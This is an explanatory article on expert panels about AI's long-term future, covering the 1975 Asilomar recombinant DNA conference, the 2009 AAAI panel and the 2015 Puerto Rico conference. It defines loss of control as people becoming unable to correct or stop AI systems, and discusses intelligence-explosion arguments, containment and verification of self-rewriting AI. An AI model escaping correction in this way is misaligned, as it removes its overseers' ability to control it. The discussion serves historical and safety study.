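# Expert panels and conferences on the long-term future of AI

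## What expert panels on AI's future are, and the 1975 Asilomar model

Expert panels on the long-term future of artificial intelligence (AI) are groups of researchers and other specialists who meet to judge where the technology is heading, what harm it could do and which research might prevent that harm. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) describes an early one, which began in 2008 when the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, brought together leading computer scientists. Charities, universities and governments have since convened others. Most panels produce a report, a set of principles or a research agenda (a published list of problems that the group thinks deserve research and funding). People often cite these texts as what "the experts" think, which is risky because how well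 a text reflects expert opinion depends on who was in the room and how they settled the wording.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds them. An intelligence explosion is a hypothesised rapid rise in AI ability as AI systems design successively better AI systems. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of a society or larger, including human extinction.

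A person can accept one of these ideas and reject the next. Someone might expect AGI but doubt an intelligence explosion because they think each further improvement will be harder to find than the last. A catastrophe could also happen without any loss of control, since a malicious person could do enormous damage with an AI that obeys every instruction.

### Panels, meetings, statements and surveys

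A study panel is a group that an organisation appoints to examine a subject and write a report on it. The members usually have months to argue, so they can give reasons and qualify them, but they cannot show how common their view is among colleagues outside the panel. A standing body returns to its questions at intervals. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) at Stanford University, for example, reports every five years. Readers can compare successive reports to see whether views have changed, but the members tend to change as well, so a new conclusion may reflect new evidence or just new people.

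A convening is a single invitation-only meeting, whether or not it publishes a document. It can show whether people who rarely talk to each other can agree on anything in person. It is poor evidence about a whole field, because the organisers choose whom to invite and people who dislike the idea can decline.

A signature statement is a fixed text that people may sign but cannot amend. One example, discussed in *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), is the March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Signatures show that particular people will publicly back the exact text, which is useful to know if somebody claims that no serious researcher holds the view. Readers can infer almost nothing from a missing signature, because the person may disagree, dislike one phrase, or never have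 seen the letter.

Only a survey has a denominator. The researchers who run it put the same questions to a defined population, and they can report how far opinion is spread without asking anybody to compromise. But respondents may answer in minutes and without hearing the other side, small changes of wording can move the results, and the people who reply may differ from those who don't. (There is also a problem that no format cures: skill at building AI systems is not the same as skill at predicting what they will do to the world.)

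### What shapes a panel's text

Organizers settle much of a panel's outcome when they choose whom to invite. The people who know a technology best often have the most to lose from limits on it, while outsiders may care about other harms and misjudge what is technically feasible. The outcome also depends on the panel's mandate, meaning the questions, time horizon and limits it receives before it starts. If the mandate covers only the next fifteen years, the members may leave out superintelligence altogether, and a careless reader will take the omission as a sign that there is little to worry about.

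The organisers also need a rule for deciding which sentences to keep in the text. If 100 people vote and a sentence needs 90 votes, any 11 people can block it, so only sentences that hardly anyone objects to will survive. If a sentence needs only 10 votes, it can be published even when the other 90 people object, and two contradictory sentences can both pass. A rule that requires a set share well above half is called a supermajority threshold.

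A group also has to decide how to handle dissent from members who are outvoted. It can print a minority opinion, publish the vote counts, or word its report vaguely enough that both sides can sign. If it does none of these, readers cannot tell whether the panel was unanimous or split 60 to 40.

### Asilomar, February 1975

Molecular biologists held this kind of meeting before AI researchers did, in 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The AAAI panel met there in 2009, partly for the symbolism, and the Future of Life Institute's 2017 AI principles are named after Asilomar.

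Their subject was recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, phoned him to object. Cobb (2025), a historian of the field, writes in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that Berg at first dismissed the worry, but talked to colleagues and dropped the experiment a few months later.

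Other biologists were soon planning similar work. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues, acting as a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, published a letter in *Science* titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signatories admitted that they were judging potential risk and had few data on actual harm. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant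 DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium.

The meeting ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the press. The organisers invited people whom the session chairmen had picked, people who were doing or considering recombinant DNA research, and experts on its hazards, but Cobb writes that Berg seems to have largely chosen the participants himself. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, sent a document but no delegate. One member later said that a single left-wing guest among a hundred and fifty would have been a set-up.

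The organisers deliberately kept biological weapons off the agenda. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the opening session that the new technique was possibly the most potent one available for biological warfare, but that the meeting was not designed to address this. A working group on plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria pass around) had just proposed that the final statement call for a treaty banning military use. When participants asked why the organisers had left this out of their draft, Baltimore replied that opinion had split over whether the issue was practical or a philosophical matter of free inquiry. Berg then proposed a milder sentence, which said that some experiments should not go ahead even with the best containment then available, and it passed with few dissenters. As Cobb notes, we now know that the Soviet Union had already begun a weapons programme that used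 recombinant DNA.

The Asilomar programme included a session on ethical and legal concerns, but it seems to have been mostly about law. One of the four non-scientists who took part recalls, in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), that their job was to warn the scientists how severe society's sanctions would be if a dangerous organism escaped. The programme apparently had no place for the larger question of what the technology was for. The historian Charles Weiner, whom the campaign site GMWatch (2025) quotes, held that the organisers ruled out human genetic intervention and possible abuses and kept to "the means, not the ends". The biologist Robert Sinsheimer complained in 1975, in words that Inf'OGM (2025) reprints, that nobody gave explicit consideration to the broader social or ethical implications.

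Small groups of specialists had drafted working papers before the conference. At the end of the third day the organisers wrote a provisional statement, and in the final session the participants debated each section and voted on amendments by show of hands. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, opposed both the pause and any declaration, although he had signed the letter of 1974. After the conference, the organisers rewrote the text using the votes and later written comments, and removed a section on monitoring compliance that the participants had never discussed. In the published *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) concede that assessments of the risks may differ, but they give no vote counts and name no dissenters.

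The rules themselves were concrete. Their principle was that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk, and they set four levels.

| Level | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not ordinarily swap genes | No mouth pipetting, staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
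| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals into bacteria | Gloves, negative air pressure, host bacteria that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Work that could produce a severe hazard to people or ecosystems | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated exhaust air, rigorously tested hosts |

The participants agreed to defer experiments too dangerous for any containment level: cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of any culture that could make a harmful product. Perhaps the cleverest safeguard was the use of weakened bacteria, which would do less harm if they escaped because they could not survive outside the laboratory. Berg and colleagues expected such strains to cut the hazard by many orders of magnitude. They said every risk rating was interim and could be raised or lowered, and they asked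 for annual workshops to reassess the ratings.

In June 1976 the director of the NIH issued rules that adopted many of these principles, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). On the same day, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, debated a total ban on the research in a heated televised meeting. Fredrickson (1991), who had directed the NIH through much of the fight, described half a decade of recriminations in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* reports that members of Congress drafted bills but were too divided to pass a law.

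### The critics, the defence and the anniversary

Critics complain that the scientists defined the problem as laboratory safety because they could solve that, and that they kept the public out while doing so. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of science whose argument Blue and Hogan adopt, says that the Asilomar model gets democracy wrong because citizens should shape a technology together, not leave it to the people who stand to profit. *Taking responsibility* (2025) argues that self-regulation gave scientists autonomy in the short run but led to "reactive distrust" later. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, reports that a few weeks before the meeting, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. If the news had come out, the whole exercise would have looked like a way of getting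 rich.

Berg acknowledged that the meeting's scope was narrow and thought it succeeded for that reason, because experts discussed plausible risks that they could do something about. He also acknowledged, in a line that *Trust in Science* quotes, that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". Public debate followed anyway, in Cambridge and elsewhere, but the restrictions did little damage to the field. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that local regulation around Boston made the commercial biotechnology industry possible there. That counts against the fear Berg described, though the evidence comes from only one region.

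The best defence of the 1975 rules is that they worked and were then relaxed. According to Xconomy, officials relaxed them over the following years as laboratory experience accumulated and the feared dangers failed to appear, which is what the Summary Statement had called for. *Scientific slop*, a paper on AI and genomics, instead attributes the change to competitive pressure. Both explanations could be true. It is also hard to know how much credit the rules deserve, because the years without a disaster could mean either that they prevented harm or that the hazard was always small.

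Some of the original participants had doubts about repeating the Asilomar exercise. Blue and Hogan report that attendees at a review meeting in 2000 concluded that the model no longer suited biotechnology, because opinion had polarised and commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves.

In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for the conference's 50th anniversary. To answer the critics, the organisers brought in social scientists, policymakers, activists, artists and members of Indigenous groups. About a fifth of attendees were younger researchers. This time the agenda included biological weapons. In Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), Michael Imperiale, a biologist at the University of Michigan, said that leaving the matter to experts had been right in 1975, when very few people could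 do the work. He no longer thinks researchers alone should decide, and he finds it hard to imagine such a meeting happening again now that the tools are cheap and widespread.

The wider group produced 27 separate "entreaties" instead of a common text, and any document that 10 per cent of attendees endorsed could appear. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) argues that the scientists of 1975 bound themselves to something, which gave the NIH a commitment it could turn into rules, whereas the signers of an entreaty only ask other people to act. The guest list is not necessarily to blame for this, since the 2025 meeting had five broad themes where the earlier one had a single urgent question, and it had no moratorium to decide on.

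The broader invitation did not satisfy everyone who wanted the public involved. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reported an open statement in which campaigners and academics disputed the democratic legitimacy of any conclusions the meeting might reach. Cobb, who attended, heard no debate on human genetic engineering and little on experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though the organisers had explicitly raised the virus work as a topic. In 1975, the chair had to issue a ruling to keep weapons out of the discussion.

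## 2008–2009: The AAAI panel finds loss of control unlikely

Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, commissioned the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures in 2008 while he was president of the AAAI, and chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. His motive was partly defensive. He told The New York Times in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) that "sooner or later we would have to make some sort of statement", because people were talking more and more loudly about the rise of intelligent machines. Some of them looked forward to a "singularity", when machines overtake human intelligence and the world changes faster than anyone can follow. Horvitz compared such ideas to the Rapture, the Christian belief that God will carry the faithful up to heaven.

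The mandate was nevertheless broad. Horvitz asked the members to consider whether and when machines might match or surpass human abilities, respond to fears about loss of control, and think about guidelines for research and policies that might constrain autonomous systems. In the blog post *Imagining the Singularity in 1965* (2009), a reader who had found the newspaper account rather dull wrote that the full mandate was more ambitious and that the panel was evidently taking the subject seriously.

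### How the panel worked and who was on it

The members began talking by email and phone in mid-2008, in three subgroups, and most of them met privately at Asilomar in February 2009. Horvitz and Selman's web page for the panel has a photograph of 19 of the 25 members, dated 21–22 February. The *New York Times* gives the date as 25 February, which is probably a mistake. Campbell (2009) writes in the *New Scientist* article *Smart machines* that the members went there to debate and seek consensus, but the chairs published no voting rule or vote counts.

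On 15 July the chairs and six other members gave an hour-long public briefing at a large AI conference in Pasadena. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) announced the briefing as highlights of the panel's deliberations. The interim report followed in August, signed by the two chairs but not by the other 23 members.

Horvitz picked people from many areas of AI. The table groups them by main field, although several would fit in more than one row. Horvitz had also trained as a doctor.

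| Main field | Members |
|---|---|
| Machine learning | Tom Dietterich, David McAllester, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, David Waltz |
| Reasoning, planning and decision-making | Craig Boutilier, Tom Dean, Eric Horvitz, Alan Mackworth, Sheila McIlraith, Bart Selman |
| Systems of many interacting agents, including markets | Toru Ishida, Sarit Kraus, David Parkes, Milind Tambe, Michael Wellman |
| Robotics | Diana Spears, Peter Stone, Sebastian Thrun, Manuela Veloso |
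| Language and web search | Oren Etzioni, Barbara Grosz |
| Medical computing | Greg Cooper |
| AI and law | Edwina Rissland |
| Cognitive science and philosophy | Margaret Boden |

Sources conflict on which fields the panel's members came from. In the interim report, Horvitz and Selman call the members computer scientists and leading AI researchers. AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the first report of the Stanford study that grew out of this panel, describes a group of AI experts "along with scholars of cognitive science, philosophy, and law". Campbell also counted ethical and legal scholars among the 25 members.

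The membership list mostly supports the chairs' version. Boden, the only member whose career was mainly outside computer science, represented both cognitive science and philosophy. Rissland represented law, but she was a professor of computer science who studied how programs could reason from legal cases. The AI100 description is accurate about which subjects were represented, but it makes these two people sound like a larger group. Waltz, who chaired the subgroup on ethical and legal questions, was a computer scientist. The subgroup recommended engaging ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars, which suggests that the panel had few of them.

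Grosz and Stone, who were both panel members, later wrote in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (2018) that Horvitz had intended a "largely field-internal reflection".

Wallach and Allen (2009) pointed out in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that nobody who attended the panel came from machine ethics, the study of how to build machines that make morally acceptable decisions. They had just written a book on the field. The panel had to judge the ideas of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who forecast a happy singularity, and Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who had popularised the term, but neither was a member.

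### The subgroup on pace, concerns and control

McAllester, who led a computer science institute in Chicago, chaired the subgroup on catastrophe. Its members thought that the public, novelists and futurists focused on radical outcomes and overlooked the everyday opportunities and problems of using AI. They grouped utopian and catastrophic forecasts together because both predict radical change and often assume that people will lose control of the machines they build.

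The most serious idea they reviewed was the intelligence explosion, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every such activity could design better machines than people can.

The weak point in Good's argument is that it doesn't specify how much each redesign adds. If the first adds 10 points on some scale of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain will never exceed 20 points. If each adds twice as much as the one before, the total passes 1,000 points at the seventh redesign. The time each redesign takes also matters, because people would have time to react if ability doubled every decade but not if it doubled every week. Good's argument is compatible with all of these cases, so someone who calls an intelligence explosion unlikely has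 to specify which one they mean.

Horvitz and Selman report "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. "Overall" implies that some members disagreed, but the chairs do not say how many or describe their views.

The subgroup then suggested telling people and organisations outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely, and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It wanted AI researchers to teach outsiders about the technology's promise and turn attention back to shorter-term problems that people could act on. Paul Berg, who had organised the 1975 meeting, also favoured engaging the public when the New York Times asked him about the panel, but his reason was that if scientists wait too long, the two sides become entrenched, as they had over genetically modified food. The subgroup's advice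 was mostly about correcting the public, and the interim report does not discuss what researchers might learn from the exchange.

The subgroup did request two kinds of research, and both requests are hard to reconcile with the idea that there was nothing to worry about. Its members broadly agreed on the value of methods for understanding and verifying the full range of a complex system's behaviours, so that fewer of them come as a surprise. Verifying a program means showing, ideally by mathematical proof, that it will stay within set limits in every situation it could meet, whereas testing covers only the situations somebody thought to try. Proof is hard enough for ordinary software. It is much harder for a system that learns, or that works among people in the open world, because its designers cannot list in advance everything it will encounter. Horvitz (2014) recalls in *One-Hundred Year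 Study on Artificial Intelligence* that the panel reviewed methods that could be seen as modern, more formal versions of Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics.

Only some of the members made the second request. They wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish classes of accelerating intelligence, so that technical work could show how likely and how risky each one was. This is sensible, but it fits poorly with the advice on outreach. If researchers still had to define an intelligence explosion before they could estimate its likelihood, it was early to start assuring the public that one was unlikely.

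### The other two subgroups

Tambe's subgroup looked at nearer-term disruption. Its members wanted more research on privacy, on machines that can explain their reasoning and their uncertainty, and on smooth handovers between automated systems and people. (Horvitz's later example of a bad handover was China Airlines flight 006, a jumbo jet that went into a steep dive in 1985 after the captain switched off the autopilot.) Their most concrete worry was crime. Campbell describes a virus that would sit on a smartphone, read the owner's messages, diary and bank details, and then impersonate the owner with little guidance from the thieves. Most of the researchers thought they could write such a virus themselves. Mitchell said of organised criminals, "If we could do it, they could." The chairs knew of no such attacks yet but recommended starting on defences before any evidence appeared, whereas the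 panel had found the lack of evidence for loss of control reassuring.

Waltz's subgroup asked who should be liable when an autonomous system causes harm that nobody foresaw, especially in medicine or the targeting of weapons. It also discussed machines that display feelings they do not have. Horvitz had built such a program to ask patients about their symptoms. When a mother told it that her child had diarrhoea, the face on the screen said it was sorry to hear that. A physician praised the idea to Horvitz and added, "I have no time for that."

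### The missing argument

The chairs' interim report gives no argument for its conclusion about catastrophe. It gives no probability or time horizon and does not answer any specific step in Good's reasoning. The omission matters more than it would in most interim reports because the subgroup had advised scientists to explain why they were comfortable.

Part of the rationale appeared elsewhere. Campbell reports that most members doubted an intelligence explosion would come in the foreseeable future because no existing project looked likely to produce systems that could improve themselves. Dietterich added that much AI research aimed at "idiot-savants", programs that do one narrow thing well. This was a fair argument about the next few years, but it is much weaker over longer periods, since somebody can start a new project at any time. The members all agreed that human-level AI was possible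 in principle, but their estimates of when it might arrive ran from 20 years to 1,000. Even over 20 years, the limits of the projects running in 2009 offered little reassurance.

The interim report also dropped the words "foreseeable future", so a claim that an intelligence explosion was not coming soon became a general claim that it was unlikely. Neither of the reported reasons has much to do with loss of control, because people could lose control of a system that never redesigns itself.

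The interim report comes closest to giving a reason when the chairs explain how 2009 differed from 1975. They wrote that they chose Asilomar mostly because it was a fabulous place to think, and that they wanted a report as crisp and readable as the one from the biologists' 1975 meeting there. But the biologists had met during a moratorium to deal with urgent new developments, while AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", at a pace its researchers openly called somewhat disappointing. Some panellists thought that the sense of urgency came from non-experts, and the chairs mentioned a book and a forthcoming film about the singularity. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman later recalled much the same mood, saying that the field needed careful study but that the warnings came from outside it and seemed too alarmist.

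In 2009 the people on this panel knew more than almost anyone about how slowly AI was progressing. The slow progress was evidence that there was no emergency that year, but it could not rule out a sudden change of pace. The same passage of the report contains signs of such a change. The chairs noted that companies were putting AI into practical use faster than before, and that ready-made toolkits were about to give sophisticated methods to developers outside the research community.

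### Disagreement inside the panel

McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on control, discussed the singularity that July with Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist who knew him. According to Fortnow (2009), in *The Singularity*, McAllester would not commit to a date but said that it could happen in the next couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually. He expected that people would first be able to converse easily with computers, and that an "AI Chain Reaction", his name for an intelligence explosion, would follow. Fortnow disagreed because he believed that people think in ways that computers never can. The interim report's summary of the subgroup does not mention McAllester's opinion.

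Mitchell's position had also changed. He told the New York Times that he had arrived very optimistic about AI and had thought that Kurzweil and Bill Joy, a software entrepreneur who feared the technology, were far off in their predictions. The meeting made him want to speak out more, especially about the mass of data companies were collecting on people's private lives. Horvitz himself suggested that researchers might do some work in a high-security laboratory, which would make little sense unless AI research could become dangerous.

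Later summaries by the organisers put more weight on disagreement than the 2009 report did. Horvitz's 2016 slides, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, list among the panel's long-term findings "differences on concerns on rise of superintelligence", a need to study the control of systems' behaviour, and the relevance of containment. Grosz, in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, also listed differences of opinion within the field about loss of control. Both wrote after AI had begun to advance quickly, and hindsight may have shaped what they emphasised. But McAllester's remarks date from July 2009, before the chairs published their report, so at least some of the disagreement was there from the start.

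Horvitz's own 2014 memo suggests that the panel had not settled the question. In it he asked whether a disastrous loss of control was possible, how it might happen, and what research would help people understand the danger. He hoped that future studies might calm anxieties by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible, which would have been unnecessary if the panel had already shown this.

### Reception and the final report that never came

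The press coverage gave almost the opposite impression from the chairs' summary. The New York Times put the story on its front page under a headline about scientists' worry, although the article said that the researchers generally discounted highly centralised superintelligences. Fortnow thought the article read a bit like bad science fiction.

People who took the intelligence explosion seriously had the opposite complaint. In an online forum, one quoted the passage on the low likelihood of radical outcomes and wrote that the panel did not seem to have published anything to justify it. Itamar Arel, an AI researcher, replied more fully in 2012, when a book on the singularity reprinted the report by Horvitz and Selman. Arel thought the report reflected the field's disappointment that no breakthrough had come, and argued that one might well come in the not so distant future. He gave deep machine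 learning, then a niche field, as an example of a new approach inspired by findings about the brain. He warned that simply dismissing the possibility of human-level AI might one day prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Vinge's reply was much friendlier. He agreed with the panel about the value of collaboration between people and machines, which he considered the most important safeguard.

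The panel's full report, which could have supplied the missing reasons, almost certainly never appeared. In July 2009 the New York Times expected it later that year, and in August the chairs wrote that it had not yet come out. The abstract of the 2012 reprint repeats that sentence. In 2026 AAAI's website still offers only the chairs' report and the slides from the Pasadena briefing, and AI100's history of the panel mentions only a "short written report".

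## 2015: The Puerto Rico conference and its research agenda

Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel that in 2009 found loss of control unlikely, joined the organising committee for the next large meeting on AI's long-term future. The Future of Life Institute, which had started in 2014 and ran almost entirely on volunteers, held it in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the aim was to find research directions that could help people get the benefits of AI while avoiding the pitfalls. Participants could agree on which problems deserved study even if they disagreed about whether fears about AI were justified, which the AAAI panel had had to judge.

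The organisers admitted no journalists and promised not to share anyone's talk or remarks without permission. The forum post *Slides online from The Future of AI* noted that they did not publicly announce the meeting until it was over. The institute later released slides for 13 of the 17 listed talks, but the panel discussions, where most of the debate presumably took place, remain private.

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, paid for the event. The institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists conference spending as 5 per cent of $2.9 million, mostly for this meeting, so the event probably cost a little under $145,000.

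### Who came

The Future of Life Institute counts 79 participants, and the caption of the conference photograph lists 79 names. The institute's attendee list, *The Future of AI* (2015), includes biographies of five people not named in the caption, so the true figure may be slightly higher. Horvitz is in neither the caption nor the attendee list. Only five of the 79 had sat on the AAAI panel: Boden, Dietterich, Mitchell, Parkes and Selman.

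About a dozen of the newcomers worked on existential risk, meaning threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. They came from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. The best known were Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who had published *Superintelligence* a few months earlier, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. Wendell Wallach, who had complained in 2009 that the AAAI panel included nobody from machine ethics, attended this time, as did Vernor Vinge, whose ideas that panel had judged in his absence.

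The economists included Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT, who had written a bestseller on automation, and Robin Hanson of George Mason University. The lawyers included Ryan Calo, who studied robotics law, and David Vladeck, who had recently run consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. Potential funders also came, including Tallinn, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Tesla, and Howie Lempel of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project.

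Industry had a large presence. At least ten of the 79 attendees worked for Google, including its general counsel. That count includes staff of DeepMind, an AI company Google had bought in January 2014. The attendee list includes no serving legislators or regulators, although one session was about how to improve legislation.

### The programme and the poll

The organisers chose four themes: the economy, the creation of human-level AI, the intelligence explosion, and law and ethics. Each theme had an overview talk on the first morning and a later session of about three hours, with small-group discussions on the beach in between.

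The programme separated the question of when human-level AI might arrive from what it would do. On the Sunday morning, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Dileep George of the start-up Vicarious, and Mitchell spoke about how and when people might build it. The programme explicitly left the question of whether such machines would have goals until the afternoon, so participants could discuss the engineering without taking a side on the danger.

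The afternoon session was titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk gave the talks, and the panel included Vinge, Yudkowsky and Shane Legg of DeepMind. Hanson, who had publicly debated Yudkowsky and doubted that AI would take off suddenly, was on the economics panel instead.

The Future of Life Institute also asked the AI researchers at the conference when human-level AI would arrive. Its *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* reports a median answer of 2045, though some researchers guessed hundreds of years or more. Its *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* reports that most expected it before 2060. The figures are consistent, but the institute gives neither the number of respondents nor the wording of the question. The wording matters because a person could reasonably give one year for a 50% chance that human-level AI has arrived and a much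 later year for near certainty.

The result was not unusual for the time. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* describes a survey of four groups of AI experts in 2012 and 2013, in which the median date for a 50 per cent chance was 2040. Only 31 per cent of the people contacted replied.

Hanson had instead been asking AI researchers how much of the distance to human-level ability their subfield had covered in the past 20 years. AI Impacts lists his results, which include answers from three people who were in Puerto Rico. Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist at Padua, said 10 per cent in 2015 and thought progress was slowing. Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London had given the same figure in 2012. Boden said 5 per cent for AI as a whole. At a constant pace, 10 per cent in 20 years means 200 years for the full distance, and 5 per cent means 400. Much of the gap between these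 figures and 2045 comes from assuming a constant pace, since someone who names a date can assume that progress will speed up.

### How opinion had moved

In his talk, Selman recalled that the AAAI panel had found the warnings alarmist and said that many AI researchers had changed their view within five years. He is a good witness because he attended both meetings, but he was giving an impression rather than survey results. Only five of the 79 participants in Puerto Rico had been on the panel, so the mood could have differed between the two meetings even if nobody had changed their mind.

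Eight of the panel's 25 members are on the list of prominent signatories of the open letter that followed the conference: Boden, Dietterich, Etzioni, Horvitz, Mackworth, Mitchell, Parkes and Selman. The panel had already asked for research on verifying complex systems and defining an intelligence explosion, so its members could sign a call for research without giving up any of their scepticism. Their signatures suggest that they now thought the research more urgent, but are weaker evidence that any of them had come to expect a catastrophe.

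The obvious explanation for the shift is that AI had started to work. In 2009 the panel's chairs had found the field's slow, steady progress reassuring. By 2015, according to the institute, AI systems had passed many milestones that experts five years earlier had thought were decades away. Commercial incentives had also changed. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) describes a cycle in which even small improvements in performance had become worth large sums, which attracted more investment and led to further improvements.

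### The open letter

The Future of Life Institute published the letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) about a week after the conference. Its signatories state that AI research is progressing steadily and that its effect on society will probably grow. They think the benefits could be huge, perhaps even an end to disease and poverty. They therefore recommend more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", by which they mean that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They add that researchers can already work on concrete problems.

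The words "catastrophe", "extinction" and "superintelligence" do not appear in the letter. It contains no dates or probabilities, and no calls for a slowdown or new laws. It refers to the dangers only as "pitfalls", which could mean anything from an unfair loan decision to the end of humanity. The letter also does not define the "we" whose wishes AI systems should follow, which matters because a dictator's surveillance system might do exactly what its owner wants.

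This vagueness let people sign for different reasons. A signer could believe superintelligence was centuries away and want safer self-driving cars, or fear extinction and want mathematicians to start working on the risk at once. More research funding would serve both aims. Yudkowsky and Bostrom signed, as did the heads of AI research at companies trying to build more capable systems. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three pioneers of neural networks, all signed. Hinton and Bengio later warned that AI could cause human extinction, and LeCun became one of the best-known critics of that idea.

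More than 8,600 people had signed the letter by the end of 2015, and the count later passed 11,000. The number is good evidence that research on AI safety had become respectable, but almost no evidence of how many AI researchers feared a disaster. Press coverage added some alarm that the letter lacked. The Register (2015) introduced the institute by its mission of reducing existential risks and named Stephen Hawking, Musk and the actor Morgan Freeman as its advisers before quoting the letter's mild sentences.

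Researchers were also willing to sign a more specific text. Later that year the institute worked with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and others on a letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. More than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed it, including six past presidents of AAAI.

### The research priorities

Russell wrote the accompanying research agenda with Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and the president of the Future of Life Institute. Two of the conference's local organisers contributed heavily to the first draft, and participants commented on it. The agenda mentions no vote, whereas participants at the institute's next AI conference, at Asilomar in 2017, voted on that conference's principles.

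The agenda starts with economics, including the problem of whether people can live well without paid work if machines do most of it. Russell and his co-authors point out that aristocrats in the past and many citizens of Qatar today have not needed jobs, so researchers could study what made such groups flourish or fail. They stress that unemployment, unlike leisure, often brings unhappiness, self-doubt and isolation, and they ask which policies could break that link.

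The research agenda uses self-driving cars to illustrate its questions about law and ethics. If they halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, the manufacturers might receive 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. The families of the people who still died could sue, but nobody could identify the people the cars had saved. A liability rule based only on the lawsuits could therefore delay a technology that saved thousands of lives.

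The computer science part covers verification, validity, security and control, each in a near-term and a long-term version.

**Verification** means checking that engineers built a system correctly. A proof takes the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Programmers have produced such a proof for seL4, a small but complete operating-system kernel. The hardest case is an AI that rewrites itself. Suppose an AI will hand over to a new version only if it can prove that every action the new version proves safe really is safe. It must then prove that the new version's rules of proof contain no contradiction, because anything can be proved from a contradiction, including that a dangerous action is safe. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent and sufficiently strong proof system can prove its own consistency. The AI can therefore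 approve a new version that has weaker rules of proof than its own, but not one that has the same rules. After many rewrites, it would either have lost much of its ability to reason or have stopped requiring proof.

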